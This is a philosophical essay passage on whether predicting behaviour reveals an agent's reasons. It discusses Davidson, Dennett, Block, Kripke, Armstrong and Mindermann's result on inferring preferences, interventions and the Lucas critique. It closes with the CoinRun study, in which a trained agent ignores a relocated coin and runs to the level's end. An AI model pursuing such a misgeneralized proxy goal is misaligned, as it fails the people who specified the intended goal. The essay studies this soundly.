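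Predictions made in physical terms would not have this limit, but they might not mention reasons at all. Davidson imagined that scientists had built an artificial man called Art, physically identical to a human being, and could explain all his movements by physics. They could predict that Art's arm would go up at the junction, but they would still have to interpret him, as we interpret anyone else, to find out that he was signalling and why. Davidson held that even someone who knew the whole physical history of the world might be unable to predict or explain a single mental event, described as a mental event.

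Critics such as Jaegwon Kim objected that this makes reasons causes in name only. If every strict law is physical, then the poisoner's wish to spare Charles pain moves his hand because of its physical properties, and it seems not to matter that it was a wish to spare pain. Davidson later answered that one event causes another however we describe them, so it makes no sense to ask which description did the causing. That reply is consistent but not very satisfying to someone who wanted the "because" to show that the *content* of the wish mattered. His theory explains how a reason could be a cause better than it explains why a reason causes the particular action it justifies.

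### The climber

Davidson himself found a further problem. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. The climber had a reason to let go, and that reason caused him to let go, but he did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally.

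In other cases, the causal chain goes wrong after the agent has acted. In an example from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. One could exclude this case by requiring events to follow the gunman's plan fairly closely. The climber's case needs a different solution, because he had not formed a plan and the chain goes wrong between his want and the movement of his hands.

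A reason must therefore cause an action *in the right way*, and Davidson despaired of saying what the right way is. He thought it had to involve something like a process of reasoning, but he could not describe that process without using the ideas of evidence and good reasons. He still held that causation is necessary for acting on a reason, but he no longer hoped to state sufficient conditions.

The case also shows how a forecaster could be right about an act and its cause but wrong about the agent's reason. A forecaster who knew what the climber wanted, and how easily he lost his nerve, might correctly predict that this desire would make him let go. But it would be false to say that the climber dropped his companion to save himself, and saying so would portray him as a killer.

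### The non-causal reply

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in 1963 were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and Davidson did most to overturn that consensus. Sandis (2015) argues in *One Fell Swoop* that this change seriously damaged the philosophy of action. Davidson had dismissed Anscombe, Dray, Melden and several others in a single footnote, though their positions differed a good deal, and later philosophers lost sight of useful distinctions these writers had made. Sandis wants to defend the view that reasons are not causes without completely separating the study of history from scientific explanation.

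People most often associate these writers with the argument that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas we can't say what a desire to turn on the light is without mentioning turning on the light. Davidson answered that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causal connections hold between events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the fire still had a cause. This answers the argument in that form, but philosophers have since given the logical connection between desire and action a different role.

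Schumann argues that explanations of action need no laws, not even loose ones about what normally happens. He thinks the action follows from the agent's goals and beliefs about how to achieve them, simply because of what words such as "want" mean. Davidson would object that people don't do most of the things they have some reason to do. Schumann's claim is more plausible for settled goals than for passing wishes, but even then it does not explain what it is to act because of a goal. If the poisoner has both goals, the poisoning follows from each of them, so the connection in meaning does not show which one he acted on.

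Anscombe's work suggests a better answer, that a purpose is part of what a person is doing and not a separate event that sets the body moving. Someone who poisons Charles out of mercy is sparing him pain, so he looks for a painless poison and stops if Charles's pain goes away. Someone who wants Charles out of the way is doing something else, even if he pours the same dose. Davidson accepted that we explain actions by redescribing them in this way, but he noted that when we redescribe an injury as a burn, we also mention its cause. He could say that the poisoner looks for a painless poison because the wish to spare pain is the one that causes his action.

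In *Reasons for Action* (2011), Pamela Hieronymi instead explains an action by the fact that the agent took certain considerations to settle whether to act, thereby intended to act, and carried out the intention. The poisoner may have had two considerations in mind and treated only one as settling the matter. Her account gives the agent's own reasons a clearer place than Davidson's does, because it treats them as the considerations themselves and not as states of the agent's mind. A causalist can still ask what carrying out an intention involves if the intention does not cause the movement.

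Non-causalists can use Davidson's climber example against him. If "in the right way" only means "in the way that reasons lead to actions when people act on them", the causal account relies on the idea it was meant to explain. Davidson more or less conceded this. His challenge still shows that an account of acting for a reason must do more than justify the act, but the climber example shows that adding a cause is not enough.

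### If the predictor is always right

Suppose a predictor is never wrong about what the poisoner will do. A follower of Davidson should ask how it makes its predictions. If it uses physics, it may have no information about reasons. If it works from beliefs and desires, success in many different situations is good evidence that it has identified them roughly correctly. It could still be wrong about which desire caused a particular act, or about whether the desire caused it in the right way.

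A follower of Anscombe or Dray should ask whether the predictor can identify the point of the act. A predictor that relies only on past frequencies can't, and one that simulates the poisoner's reasoning still has to determine whether the motive was mercy or convenience.

The two sides may disagree about a case in which nothing the poisoner did, said or thought, or would have done in other circumstances, favours one motive over the other. Davidson can say that one of the desires nevertheless caused the act. A non-causalist who thinks a purpose consists in the pattern of what someone does and thinks can reply that there is no fact about which motive the poisoner acted on, so the predictor has not missed anything.

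## Reasons as patterns that predict: Dennett's intentional stance

On Davidson's view, someone could predict everything the poisoner does and still be wrong about his reason. Dennett (1981) took nearly the opposite view in *True Believers*. He held that a person has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to predict what the person does. So once someone has found the most predictive interpretation of an agent, there is no further fact to look for.

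### Three ways to predict

Dennett separated three strategies for predicting behaviour, which he called stances. From the *physical stance*, one works out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, one can no longer predict its behaviour from its design and has to go back to physics.

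From the *intentional stance*, one treats the thing as a rational agent and makes a forecast in three steps:

1. Work out which beliefs the agent ought to have, given its situation and purpose.
2. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
3. Work out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predict that.

The predictor starts by assuming that agents believe the truths that matter to their interests, if they have had a chance to learn them, and that they want such things as food, comfort and survival. Philosophers call this generous assumption "charity". An agent can also have false beliefs, but each needs a special history, usually made up of true beliefs. For example, a man may wrongly think a shop is open because he correctly remembers an honest friend telling him so. The predictor also assumes perfect rationality at first, then assumes less as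 the agent's conduct requires.

A friend who reasons that the colleague wants to catch the 5:20 bus, and so will leave at about 5:10, uses the intentional stance. The observer who extrapolates from a record of past departures uses none of the three stances, so Dennett's view gives no grounds for saying the observer knows the colleague's reason, however good the forecasts are.

### What counts as a believer

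Dennett claimed that anything whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. To believe that it is raining, for example, is to be a system of this kind whose behaviour is best predicted by an interpretation that includes that belief.

Dennett excluded objects for which the intentional stance adds no predictive power, since it would otherwise seem to apply to far too much. His example was the lectern in the room where he was speaking. One could treat it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and it would then do exactly what one would expect. But everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, and he had chosen its beliefs to fit. With a chess computer, the stance does help with prediction. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps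 only half a dozen are worth considering, and someone who assumes that the computer wants to win can discard the rest without knowing anything about its circuits.

A thermostat is a borderline case of a believer. It can be said to believe the room is too cold and to want it warmer, but the same device could control the water level in a tank if connected differently, so little about it is specific to heat. Dennett imagined adding an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for another job and its internal organisation more complicated. He concluded that a behavioural test for belief also severely limits what a believer can be like inside.

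### The Martian and the Earthling

Robert Nozick suggested an objection in which Martians are so good at physics that they can predict everything people do by tracking particles. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict us than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat. If having beliefs depends on being predictable from that stance, we might seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of less clever observers.

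Dennett replied with a prediction contest. A Martian and an Earthling watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. The caller, whom she addresses as "dear", is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag.

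The Martian makes the same prediction but needs vastly more information. For example, he has to calculate that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away, because otherwise it would hit another vehicle. The Earthling knows nothing about the junction, so his success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how the Earthling knew that the person who got out at the shop would get back into the car.

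Dennett thought the Martian was missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martian can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But he may not notice that countless other movements, even by a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market because they are all ways of ordering 500 shares. The Martian's forecasts are perfectly accurate, so Dennett did not think that just any accurate prediction gives an agent's reasons.

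A fair objection is that the Martian could calculate those other cases too. He could suppose that the broker used a different finger or telephone, and find the same effect on the market each time. He would then know every fact that the pattern summarises, and might seem to lack only a convenient summary. Dennett's comparison with spark plugs suggests an answer. Someone who doesn't realise that other devices can do a spark plug's job has not understood the engine, even if he can describe one plug perfectly. Similarly, a Martian who had calculated a million cases would still have to see what they had in common, and once he saw it, he would know what the broker was doing.

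Dennett admitted that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes against an Earthling already treats him as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. He thought this supported his view, since intelligent beings can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and those they communicate with.

### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses a test from information theory to answer the suspicion that the pattern exists only in the observer's mind. He printed six frames of 900 dots each, all generated from the same pattern of alternating black and white bars, with different amounts of random noise added. Listing the colour of every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. By Dennett's test, if a shorter description is possible, the data contain a real pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it; otherwise, they are random.

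Suppose nine of the 900 dots don't fit the bars. Ten bits are enough to number any one dot, so one can send a short description of the bars and about 90 bits of exceptions. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, numbering them would take more bits than sending the whole frame, but an efficient code could still transmit the noise in about 730 bits. If half are wrong, there is no longer a pattern, because describing the frame as bars with exceptions saves nothing.

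Describing people by their beliefs and desires saves far more work. If someone throws a brick at a woman's head, we can easily predict that she will duck, but in practice we couldn't predict it by tracing the light to her eyes and the signals through her nerves. People don't always act as predicted, because they are forgetful, tired and sometimes irrational, but a pattern with noise in it can still be real.

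Dennett uses the example of the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It has a grid of cells, each of which is on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. These rules determine everything that happens on the grid. Mathematicians have proved that one could build a general-purpose computer out of such cells, using trillions of them, and it could run a chess program. An observer who knew only the rules could predict every cell perfectly, but would have to follow a few trillion cells through perhaps hundreds of thousands of steps to find the program's next move. An observer who recognised the chess player could instead work out White's best move and predict that. The second prediction is riskier, because the program may play badly.

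A pattern can pass this test without being a reason. "He leaves at 5:10 every working day, except on these three" is a short, accurate description of the colleague's year, so his habit is a real pattern too, but it is not his reason for leaving. To be a reason, the pattern must be one of rational coherence among beliefs, desires and actions. Dennett, borrowing from Anscombe, called this the "order which is there".

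Dennett also argued that such patterns have causal powers. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the crowd more than changing its colour or lettering. This answers the objection that the content of a wish seems to have no effect better than Davidson did, because it identifies an intervention that would show the content making a difference. But Dennett thought that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has already found a causal power. Establishing a causal power takes evidence from interventions, such as changing the sign, because prediction alone isn't enough. A barometer, for example, predicts storms without causing them.

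### Two good interpretations of Ella

If the best interpretation settles what someone believes, two equally good interpretations may pose a problem. Dennett imagined that Brown and Jones each have an interpretation of a woman called Ella. The interpretations mostly agree, and both predict her behaviour well over the years. Each is sometimes wrong where the other is right, and neither Brown nor Jones can find a way to improve. Then Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

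Dennett denied that Ella's suicide would show that Brown had understood her better. Jones can treat his failed prediction as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Ella's life could contain two real patterns, with no deeper fact about which one describes what she really believes. Davidson compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperatures, but Dennett thought rival interpretations could differ in substance, even about whether someone will kill herself.

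Dennett's argument is consistent, but his view is hardest to accept here, because many people would say that Ella either wanted to die or did not, whichever interpretation had the better predictive record. He conceded that evidence from the last seconds before she acted would favour Brown, and that more detailed evidence from earlier might have done so too. But he thought that using such detail meant dropping to the design or physical stance.

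### Block's look-up machine

Things that don't think may also pass a behavioural test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block asked readers to imagine that programmers take every conversation someone could type in an hour and store in a machine all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

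Block was attacking the idea that intelligence, in the sense of possessing thought or reason, is just a capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. His argument runs:

1. If that idea is correct, anything with the capacity is intelligent.
2. The look-up machine has the capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent, because all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.
4. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on the internal processing that produces it.

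Block supported the third premise with a story about Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so his brilliant play is no evidence of his own intelligence. Block allowed that Martians with minds very different from ours could be intelligent. His view only requires that some ways of producing the behaviour don't count as intelligent.

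Dennett replies that no such machine could exist. Block considered a rough estimate of 10^1500 possible strings for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. In *True Believers*, Dennett noted that giving a system even ten per cent more inputs, or words to recognise, tends to multiply its complexity many times over, which is called combinatorial explosion. Because the brain is compact and fast, he inferred that it must use efficient general principles. On this reasoning, any real system that can converse well on any topic must contain something much more sophisticated than a list.

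Block answered that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a view about what intelligence *is*. He added that amending the definition to require a system to avoid combinatorial explosion puts a condition on its internal processing, and he wanted to show that such a condition is needed. Block has the stronger argument about what having thoughts consists in, and Dennett's claim that predictability is "all there is" to being a believer is open to Block's counterexample. Dennett's reply is strong when applied to what we can infer about systems we might actually meet.

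McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the machine would be unintelligent. He estimates that it would need about 10^17,500 branching points, far too many to fit in the known universe. He also argues that nobody would have to write the replies, because if scientists had a working computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into an equivalent table. McDermott thinks we should then grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the model. This weakens Block's third premise, which relied on programmers who had thought of every reply. Someone who already believes that processing matters can still say that the conversion removed the thinking and kept only the results.

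Predicting the machine's replies may also identify reasons that belong to someone else. An observer who treated it as Aunt Bertha would predict its replies well. If it declined to discuss a neighbour's divorce, the observer might say that it disapproved of gossip. The description "it says what Bertha would say" is vastly shorter than the list of replies, so the pattern is real by Dennett's test. Block could accept all this and still say that the disapproval belongs to Bertha, or to the programmers' idea of her.

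### Predicting people without reading their minds

The philosopher Kristin Andrews argues in *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012) that people use the intentional strategy much less than Dennett claimed when he said they use it "all the time". People often predict one another's behaviour from past behaviour, social roles, stereotypes, character traits or what is normal in a situation, without considering anyone's beliefs or desires. A passenger expects a bus driver to stop at the next stop because that is what bus drivers do. People are more likely to look for reasons when something surprises them, for instance when the driver goes straight past. On Andrews's view, everyday prediction and everyday explanation are therefore often different activities, and being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other.

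Dennett could answer that expectations based on roles work only because people are broadly rational. If smoke starts to fill the bus, the passenger stops relying on what drivers normally do and expects this one to stop and open the doors. Dennett could also point out that his main claim concerns how well the intentional stance *would* predict someone, not how often people adopt it. Both replies are good, but neither refutes Andrews's observation that much successful prediction in daily life is made without considering people's reasons, even when they have reasons and could state them.

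### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has whatever attitudes best make sense of its behaviour. Dennett holds one version of this view, and several philosophers have recently applied interpretationism to language models.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, deny that language models are literally look-up machines like Block's. The models memorise some of their training text, but their capacity for this is limited, and they produce text that the training data did not contain. Millière and Buckner also reject the argument that a model can't reason because it only predicts the next token. The goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does, and later training also rewards models for things like helpfulness and honesty.

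Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggested that a model's words get their meaning from the human writing it learned from, roughly as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. But models seem able to invent names, for example for part of a picture they have just drawn with keyboard characters, and a new name has no original to copy. To explain this, Lederman and Mahowald turned to interpretationism. They proposed that if attributing beliefs and intentions to a model is the most tractable way to explain what it does, then the model has those beliefs and intentions, including the intention to call that part of the picture by that name. Simon Goldstein and Lederman have taken an interpretationist approach to what ChatGPT wants.

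Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) go further, arguing, in Millière and Buckner's summary, from the fact that people reliably and literally describe language models as answering questions. On their view, answering a question makes sense as an action only if the answerer has beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies the description also justifies attributing beliefs and intentions to the model. A sceptic can reply that people also say a search engine answers questions, and that they don't mean to settle a dispute about minds by saying so. Dennett's test is more demanding, because under it the attributions are justified only if they predict what the model will do next.

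Many critics think that attributing attitudes to language models is a category mistake that comes from anthropomorphism. Milder critics treat the attributions as a useful fiction. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) raise the more specific problem that models' answers vary with the wording of the prompt. If a model affirms a claim under one wording and denies it under another, it is hard to say which answer reflects what it believes.

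This objection should worry interpretationists most, since their own standard is reliable prediction. They can reply that people are inconsistent too, and that on Dennett's view there may be no fact about what someone believes where the interpretation stops predicting what they do. A model might have firm beliefs about arithmetic but none about a topic on which its answers are inconsistent. How often this happens is an empirical question, and findings about models from 2024 may not hold for later ones.

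Some philosophers, including David Chalmers (2025), would rather look for attitudes inside the model. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for reading beliefs and desires from a model's internal states are too fragile to use alone. They want researchers to combine these methods with severe tests of how the model behaves across many realistic contexts. This is close to asking whether a model is predictable "voluminously" as well as reliably. Like the lectern's wish to stay put, an interpretation that fits only one kind of conversation may succeed because someone picked a case that suits it.

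Desires raise a separate difficulty. Patrick Butlin (2025), whose argument Millière and Buckner also report, allows that some systems built from language models are agents, because they learn which actions help to achieve a goal over several steps. He thinks desires also require, among other things, a coherent set of goals acquired through learning, whereas designers specify the goals of most such systems. Dennett's standard does not depend on where a goal came from. Programmers gave the chess computer its goal of winning, but a player who assumes it wants to win will still predict its moves better than one who doesn't.

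## Different reasons behind the same behaviour

By Dennett's standard, the best interpretation of an agent is the one that best predicts what it does. But the same behaviour can fit two or more incompatible accounts. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The two interpretations of Ella sometimes led to different predictions, but other rival accounts equally fit everything an agent has done so far, or even everything it would ever do.

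### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke made the point about rules, using an example from arithmetic. Suppose a woman has added many pairs of numbers in her life, but never a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have answered 5. Perhaps she has always meant "quus", which Kripke defined like this:

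```
x quus y = x + y    if x and y are both less than 57
         = 5        otherwise
```

Every sum she has ever done fits both plus and quus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic wants to know what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus and not quus. The sceptic isn't questioning her memory or her arithmetic, and agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125. Kripke thought the suggestion that she meant quus was no doubt false, but that if it is false, some fact must refute it.

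An obvious answer is that she *would* have said 125 if someone had asked her earlier. Kripke's sceptic has three replies:

- She will live for a limited time and can only cope with numbers up to a certain size. Another function could match plus for all of those numbers and give 5 for the rest.
- People make systematic mistakes. Someone who always answers 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6 may be adding badly. But if what she means is whatever she tends to answer, she can never be wrong.
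- Her tendencies only describe what she will say, whereas what she means by "plus" determines what she *ought* to say.

The sceptic also rejects the argument that plus is the simpler hypothesis and so is what she meant. Simplicity may help someone choose between hypotheses about what she meant, but it doesn't make it true that she meant one rather than the other.

The solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein gives up the search for such a fact. Other people may say that a speaker means plus if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, judges the issues unresolved and describes some recent replies. Henry Jackman thinks Kripke went wrong by tying each word to its own small set of tendencies. In his view, if we interpret everything a speaker is disposed to say as a whole, we can count some of her answers as mistakes.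 James Shaw argues that she meant addition because addition is the most regular way of continuing the good answers she and others have given.

A forecaster can find out whether she is following plus or quus by asking her for 68 + 57. But no question will show whether she is following plus or a function that differs from it only for numbers too large for her to add. The forecaster could predict every answer correctly and still not know which of those two functions she was following, if there is a fact about that at all.

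### A goal, its opposite and a habit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a related result about goals. They discuss machines that try to learn what people want by watching what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Because people are not fully rational, such a machine has to work out both what a person wants and how the person gets from wanting to acting. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the problem with three terms:

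- A *policy*, π, states what the person does in every possible situation.
- A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it.
- A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It includes all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes.

The policy is therefore p(R), and the machine observes only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine has complete information about the policy, so it can already predict what the person will do in any situation and would learn nothing from further observation.

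For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to the policy. One such planner produces that policy whatever the reward function is. So behaviour alone does not rule out any goal.

A more interesting rival explanation reverses both the planner and the reward function. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. A person with planner −p who wants −R will do exactly the same things as a person with planner p who wants R, because the two minus signs cancel out.

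Suppose the colleague who leaves at 5:10 can leave either then or at 5:30. His bus usually goes at 5:20, but on some days the company runs it at 5:40 and tells everyone in advance. Give 1 to catching the bus without a long wait, and −1 to missing it or waiting a long time. Three very different men would then behave in the same way:

| | What he wants | How he chooses | Bus at 5:20 | Bus at 5:40 |
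|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational man | To catch the bus without a long wait | Takes the option he wants most | Leaves at 5:10 | Leaves at 5:30 |
| Anti-rational man | To miss the bus or wait a long time | Takes the option he wants least | Leaves at 5:10 | Leaves at 5:30 |
| Man of habit | Nothing | Follows a fixed list of what to do when | Leaves at 5:10 | Leaves at 5:30 |

The man of habit can't just leave at 5:10 every day, because his list has to cover every situation, including days when the bus is late. Changing the timetable again would not tell the three men apart. Asking them would not help either, because speech is also behaviour, so if the rational man says "Good, I caught it" as he sits down, the other two say it too.

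Some uncertainty about rewards is harmless, since doubling all the numbers in a reward function doesn't change which actions are best. But a machine built to help the colleague would make him miss his bus if it inferred −R instead of R. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine does, there is some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour under which the machine falls short of the best result by at least half the maximum possible amount.

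### Why the simplest account does not help

Most people would say that the rational man is the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other. A program for the pair is therefore nearly a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
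2. A short extra instruction turns the policy into the account "he wants nothing and follows this policy". That account is therefore about as simple as any account can be.
3. Two minus signs turn any account into its opposite, so R and −R are about equally simple.
4. A sensible account of a person contains information that the policy does not, so it is probably more complex than the account on which the person has no goal.

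Armstrong and Mindermann call the last step a conjecture and support it with examples. Suppose the colleague leaves at 5:14 when it rains and misses the bus. The policy includes the late departure, but not the fact that it is a mistake. To explain this sensibly, we have to say that he forgets how slowly he walks in the rain and that he doesn't enjoy getting wet. A full account of a person would have to cover every bias and its strength. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which actions are mistakes, and may change their minds when someone argues with them.

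A goal does let us describe behaviour much more briefly than a list does, as Dennett might object, but an account without a goal can use the same short description. If the shortest program for the colleague's policy works by calculating how to catch the bus, someone can still say that he wants nothing and habitually does whatever this program outputs. That would be strange, but only because of how the program works, not because the account is long.

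The result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible account, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their result holds in any language in which steps such as adding a minus sign are short. They also find that considering a program's running time does not help.

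People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They say nobody could learn these "normative assumptions" from observation alone, and compare the problem to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They are fairly hopeful, though, that a few such assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data.

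Looking inside the agent may also help. Suppose Alice is playing poker with three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. If she wants his money, she has probably worked out the odds from the cards. If she is attracted to him and wants him to win, she has probably judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. Her call is rational either way. An observer who could read the program in her head would see whether she estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner. But this only works if the observer knows what the parts of the program stand for, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

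### Does charity find reasons or stipulate them?

Davidson's principle of charity could serve as a normative assumption. It requires us to interpret other people as mostly believing what we consider true and mostly acting sensibly on what they believe and want. Davidson thought we have no choice but to interpret people this way. Suppose a traveller hears people use the same unfamiliar sentence whenever it rains. She can begin to learn their language only if she assumes that they usually notice the rain and are usually sincere. If she took them to be wrong about nearly everything, she would have no grounds for thinking they had beliefs at all.

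The principle of charity rules out the anti-rational man, who knows the timetable and wants to miss his bus, but every day does what he knows will get him onto it. Davidson could say that none of this man's states should be called a wish to miss the bus.

Evolution can't justify this exclusion, because an animal that hated food and always chose the worst way of avoiding it would eat as well as any other. So charity seems partly to stipulate what counts as wanting something, but the stipulation is reasonable for complete reversals like this. Programmers can write software to minimise a loss or to maximise a benefit, and nobody thinks that rewriting a program from one form to the other changes its goal. Similarly, describing a man as anti-rational may only be a confusing way of describing a rational one.

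Charity is less useful for the questions about reasons that people usually ask. Catching a bus and collecting a child are both sensible reasons to leave at 5:10, so charity gives an interpreter no reason to prefer either. Charity can also hide people's mistakes. The office workers who wanted more money for lottery tickets they had chosen themselves may really have valued those tickets more, or they may have been irrational. An interpreter who picks the first explanation because it makes the workers look sensible has not discovered their reason.

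### Interventions

The bus and the nursery do at least lead to different behaviour on some days. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, builds an account of explanation on such differences. He holds that to explain something is to show how it would have been different if other things had been different. His example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire:

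```
E = λ / (2πε₀r)
```

Here λ is the charge on each metre of wire, r is the distance from the wire, and ε₀ is a constant. The formula gives the strength of the field and shows that it would double if someone doubled the charge, and halve if someone measured it from twice as far away. It has no term for whether the wire is copper or iron, because that makes no difference.

Woodward asks what would happen under an intervention, which is a change that alters the factor in question, affects the outcome only through that factor, and is not correlated with other causes of the outcome. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, gives the example of a drug trial in which patients learn they are getting the drug. If this makes them hopeful and the hope helps them recover, the trial does not show what the drug itself does.

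Suppose the bus company withdraws the 5:20 bus. This would be a poor test of the colleague's reason if the company did it in August, when the nursery is also closed. It would also be a poor test if the observer asked him whether he would be staying later from now on, since the question might itself persuade him to stay. If the company simply withdraws the bus in an ordinary week, and announces it, the hypotheses give different forecasts:

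| | If he leaves for the bus | If he leaves for the nursery | If he leaves to avoid the man on the late shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 5:10 | 5:10 | 5:10 |
| No 5:20 bus | Another time | 5:10 | 5:10 |
| Nursery closes an hour later | 5:10 | Later | 5:10 |
| The man changes shift | 5:10 | 5:10 | Any time |

Testing predictions on held-out data covers only the row for ordinary days, where all three hypotheses are equally accurate. The announcement matters because the colleague acts on what he believes about the bus, so a false rumour that it was being withdrawn would affect him as much as a true announcement.

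The same problem can arise however much data someone collects. Woodward describes two sets of equations that imply exactly the same statistics for four quantities. Two of the quantities affect each other in the first set, while in the second those two depend only on the remaining two. Only an intervention on one of those first two quantities would show which set is right. Del Giudice, in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, warns that researchers often treat machine-learning models built for prediction as explanations. Models trained on the same data can predict equally well but suggest conflicting explanations, partly because their designers often bias them deliberately to keep them from fitting chance patterns in the data. Researchers can also intervene on models such as Centaur, which predicts human choices, by using ablation tests, in which they remove part of the model or its input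 to see what changes.

### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the main statistical models of the economy could not show what a change of policy would do. He accepted that they forecast well in the short term and would get better at it, but thought this was no evidence that they could evaluate policies.

One of his examples concerns inflation. In past data, output tended to be higher and unemployment lower when prices rose quickly. Many models therefore implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas described a simple economy in which such a pattern would appear but the policy would fail. Sellers see the price of their own goods before they know what is happening to other prices. If their price rises by more than they expected, they conclude that demand for their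 goods has probably grown, and they produce more. In simplified form:

```
extra output = a × (actual inflation − expected inflation)
```

If inflation averages 2%, sellers come to expect 2%. A year of 5% inflation then raises output by *a* × (5 − 2), or 3*a*, and an economist will find a reliable link between inflation and output. But if the government keeps inflation at 5%, sellers will come to expect 5%, and the extra output will be *a* × (5 − 5), which is zero. While the old policy lasted, the economist's equation would have predicted years left out of the fitting very well.

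Another example is a tax credit for firms that invest in equipment. Economists had estimated its effects by assuming that firms would expect any credit to last. But governments often offer such credits temporarily to get firms to invest during a slump, and a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a strong reason to buy now. With plausible figures for interest and depreciation, Lucas calculated that a credit that came and went frequently could have about seven times the effect that the usual method implied. A credit that firms could expect about one year in six would have about four and a half times the effect.

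Lucas argued that these models describe people's decisions, which change when a policy changes what people can expect. A forecaster can work out how the sellers will respond to a new policy from what they are trying to do and what they believe, but not from the old pattern alone. Lucas concluded that governments can forecast how citizens will respond only if the citizens understand the policy too.

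His argument doesn't show how large such effects are in practice. Keynesian economists later looked for shifts of this kind and mostly blamed other causes for the 1970s rise in both inflation and unemployment. Still, an economist can't find out whether a relationship will hold under a new policy by checking how well it forecast under the old one.

### The CoinRun agent

A well-known early example from machine learning uses the video game CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. They rewarded the networks only for reaching the coin, but always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level.

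The trained agent played new levels of this kind well. An observer could have predicted its route equally well by assuming that its goal was the coin or that it was the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often.

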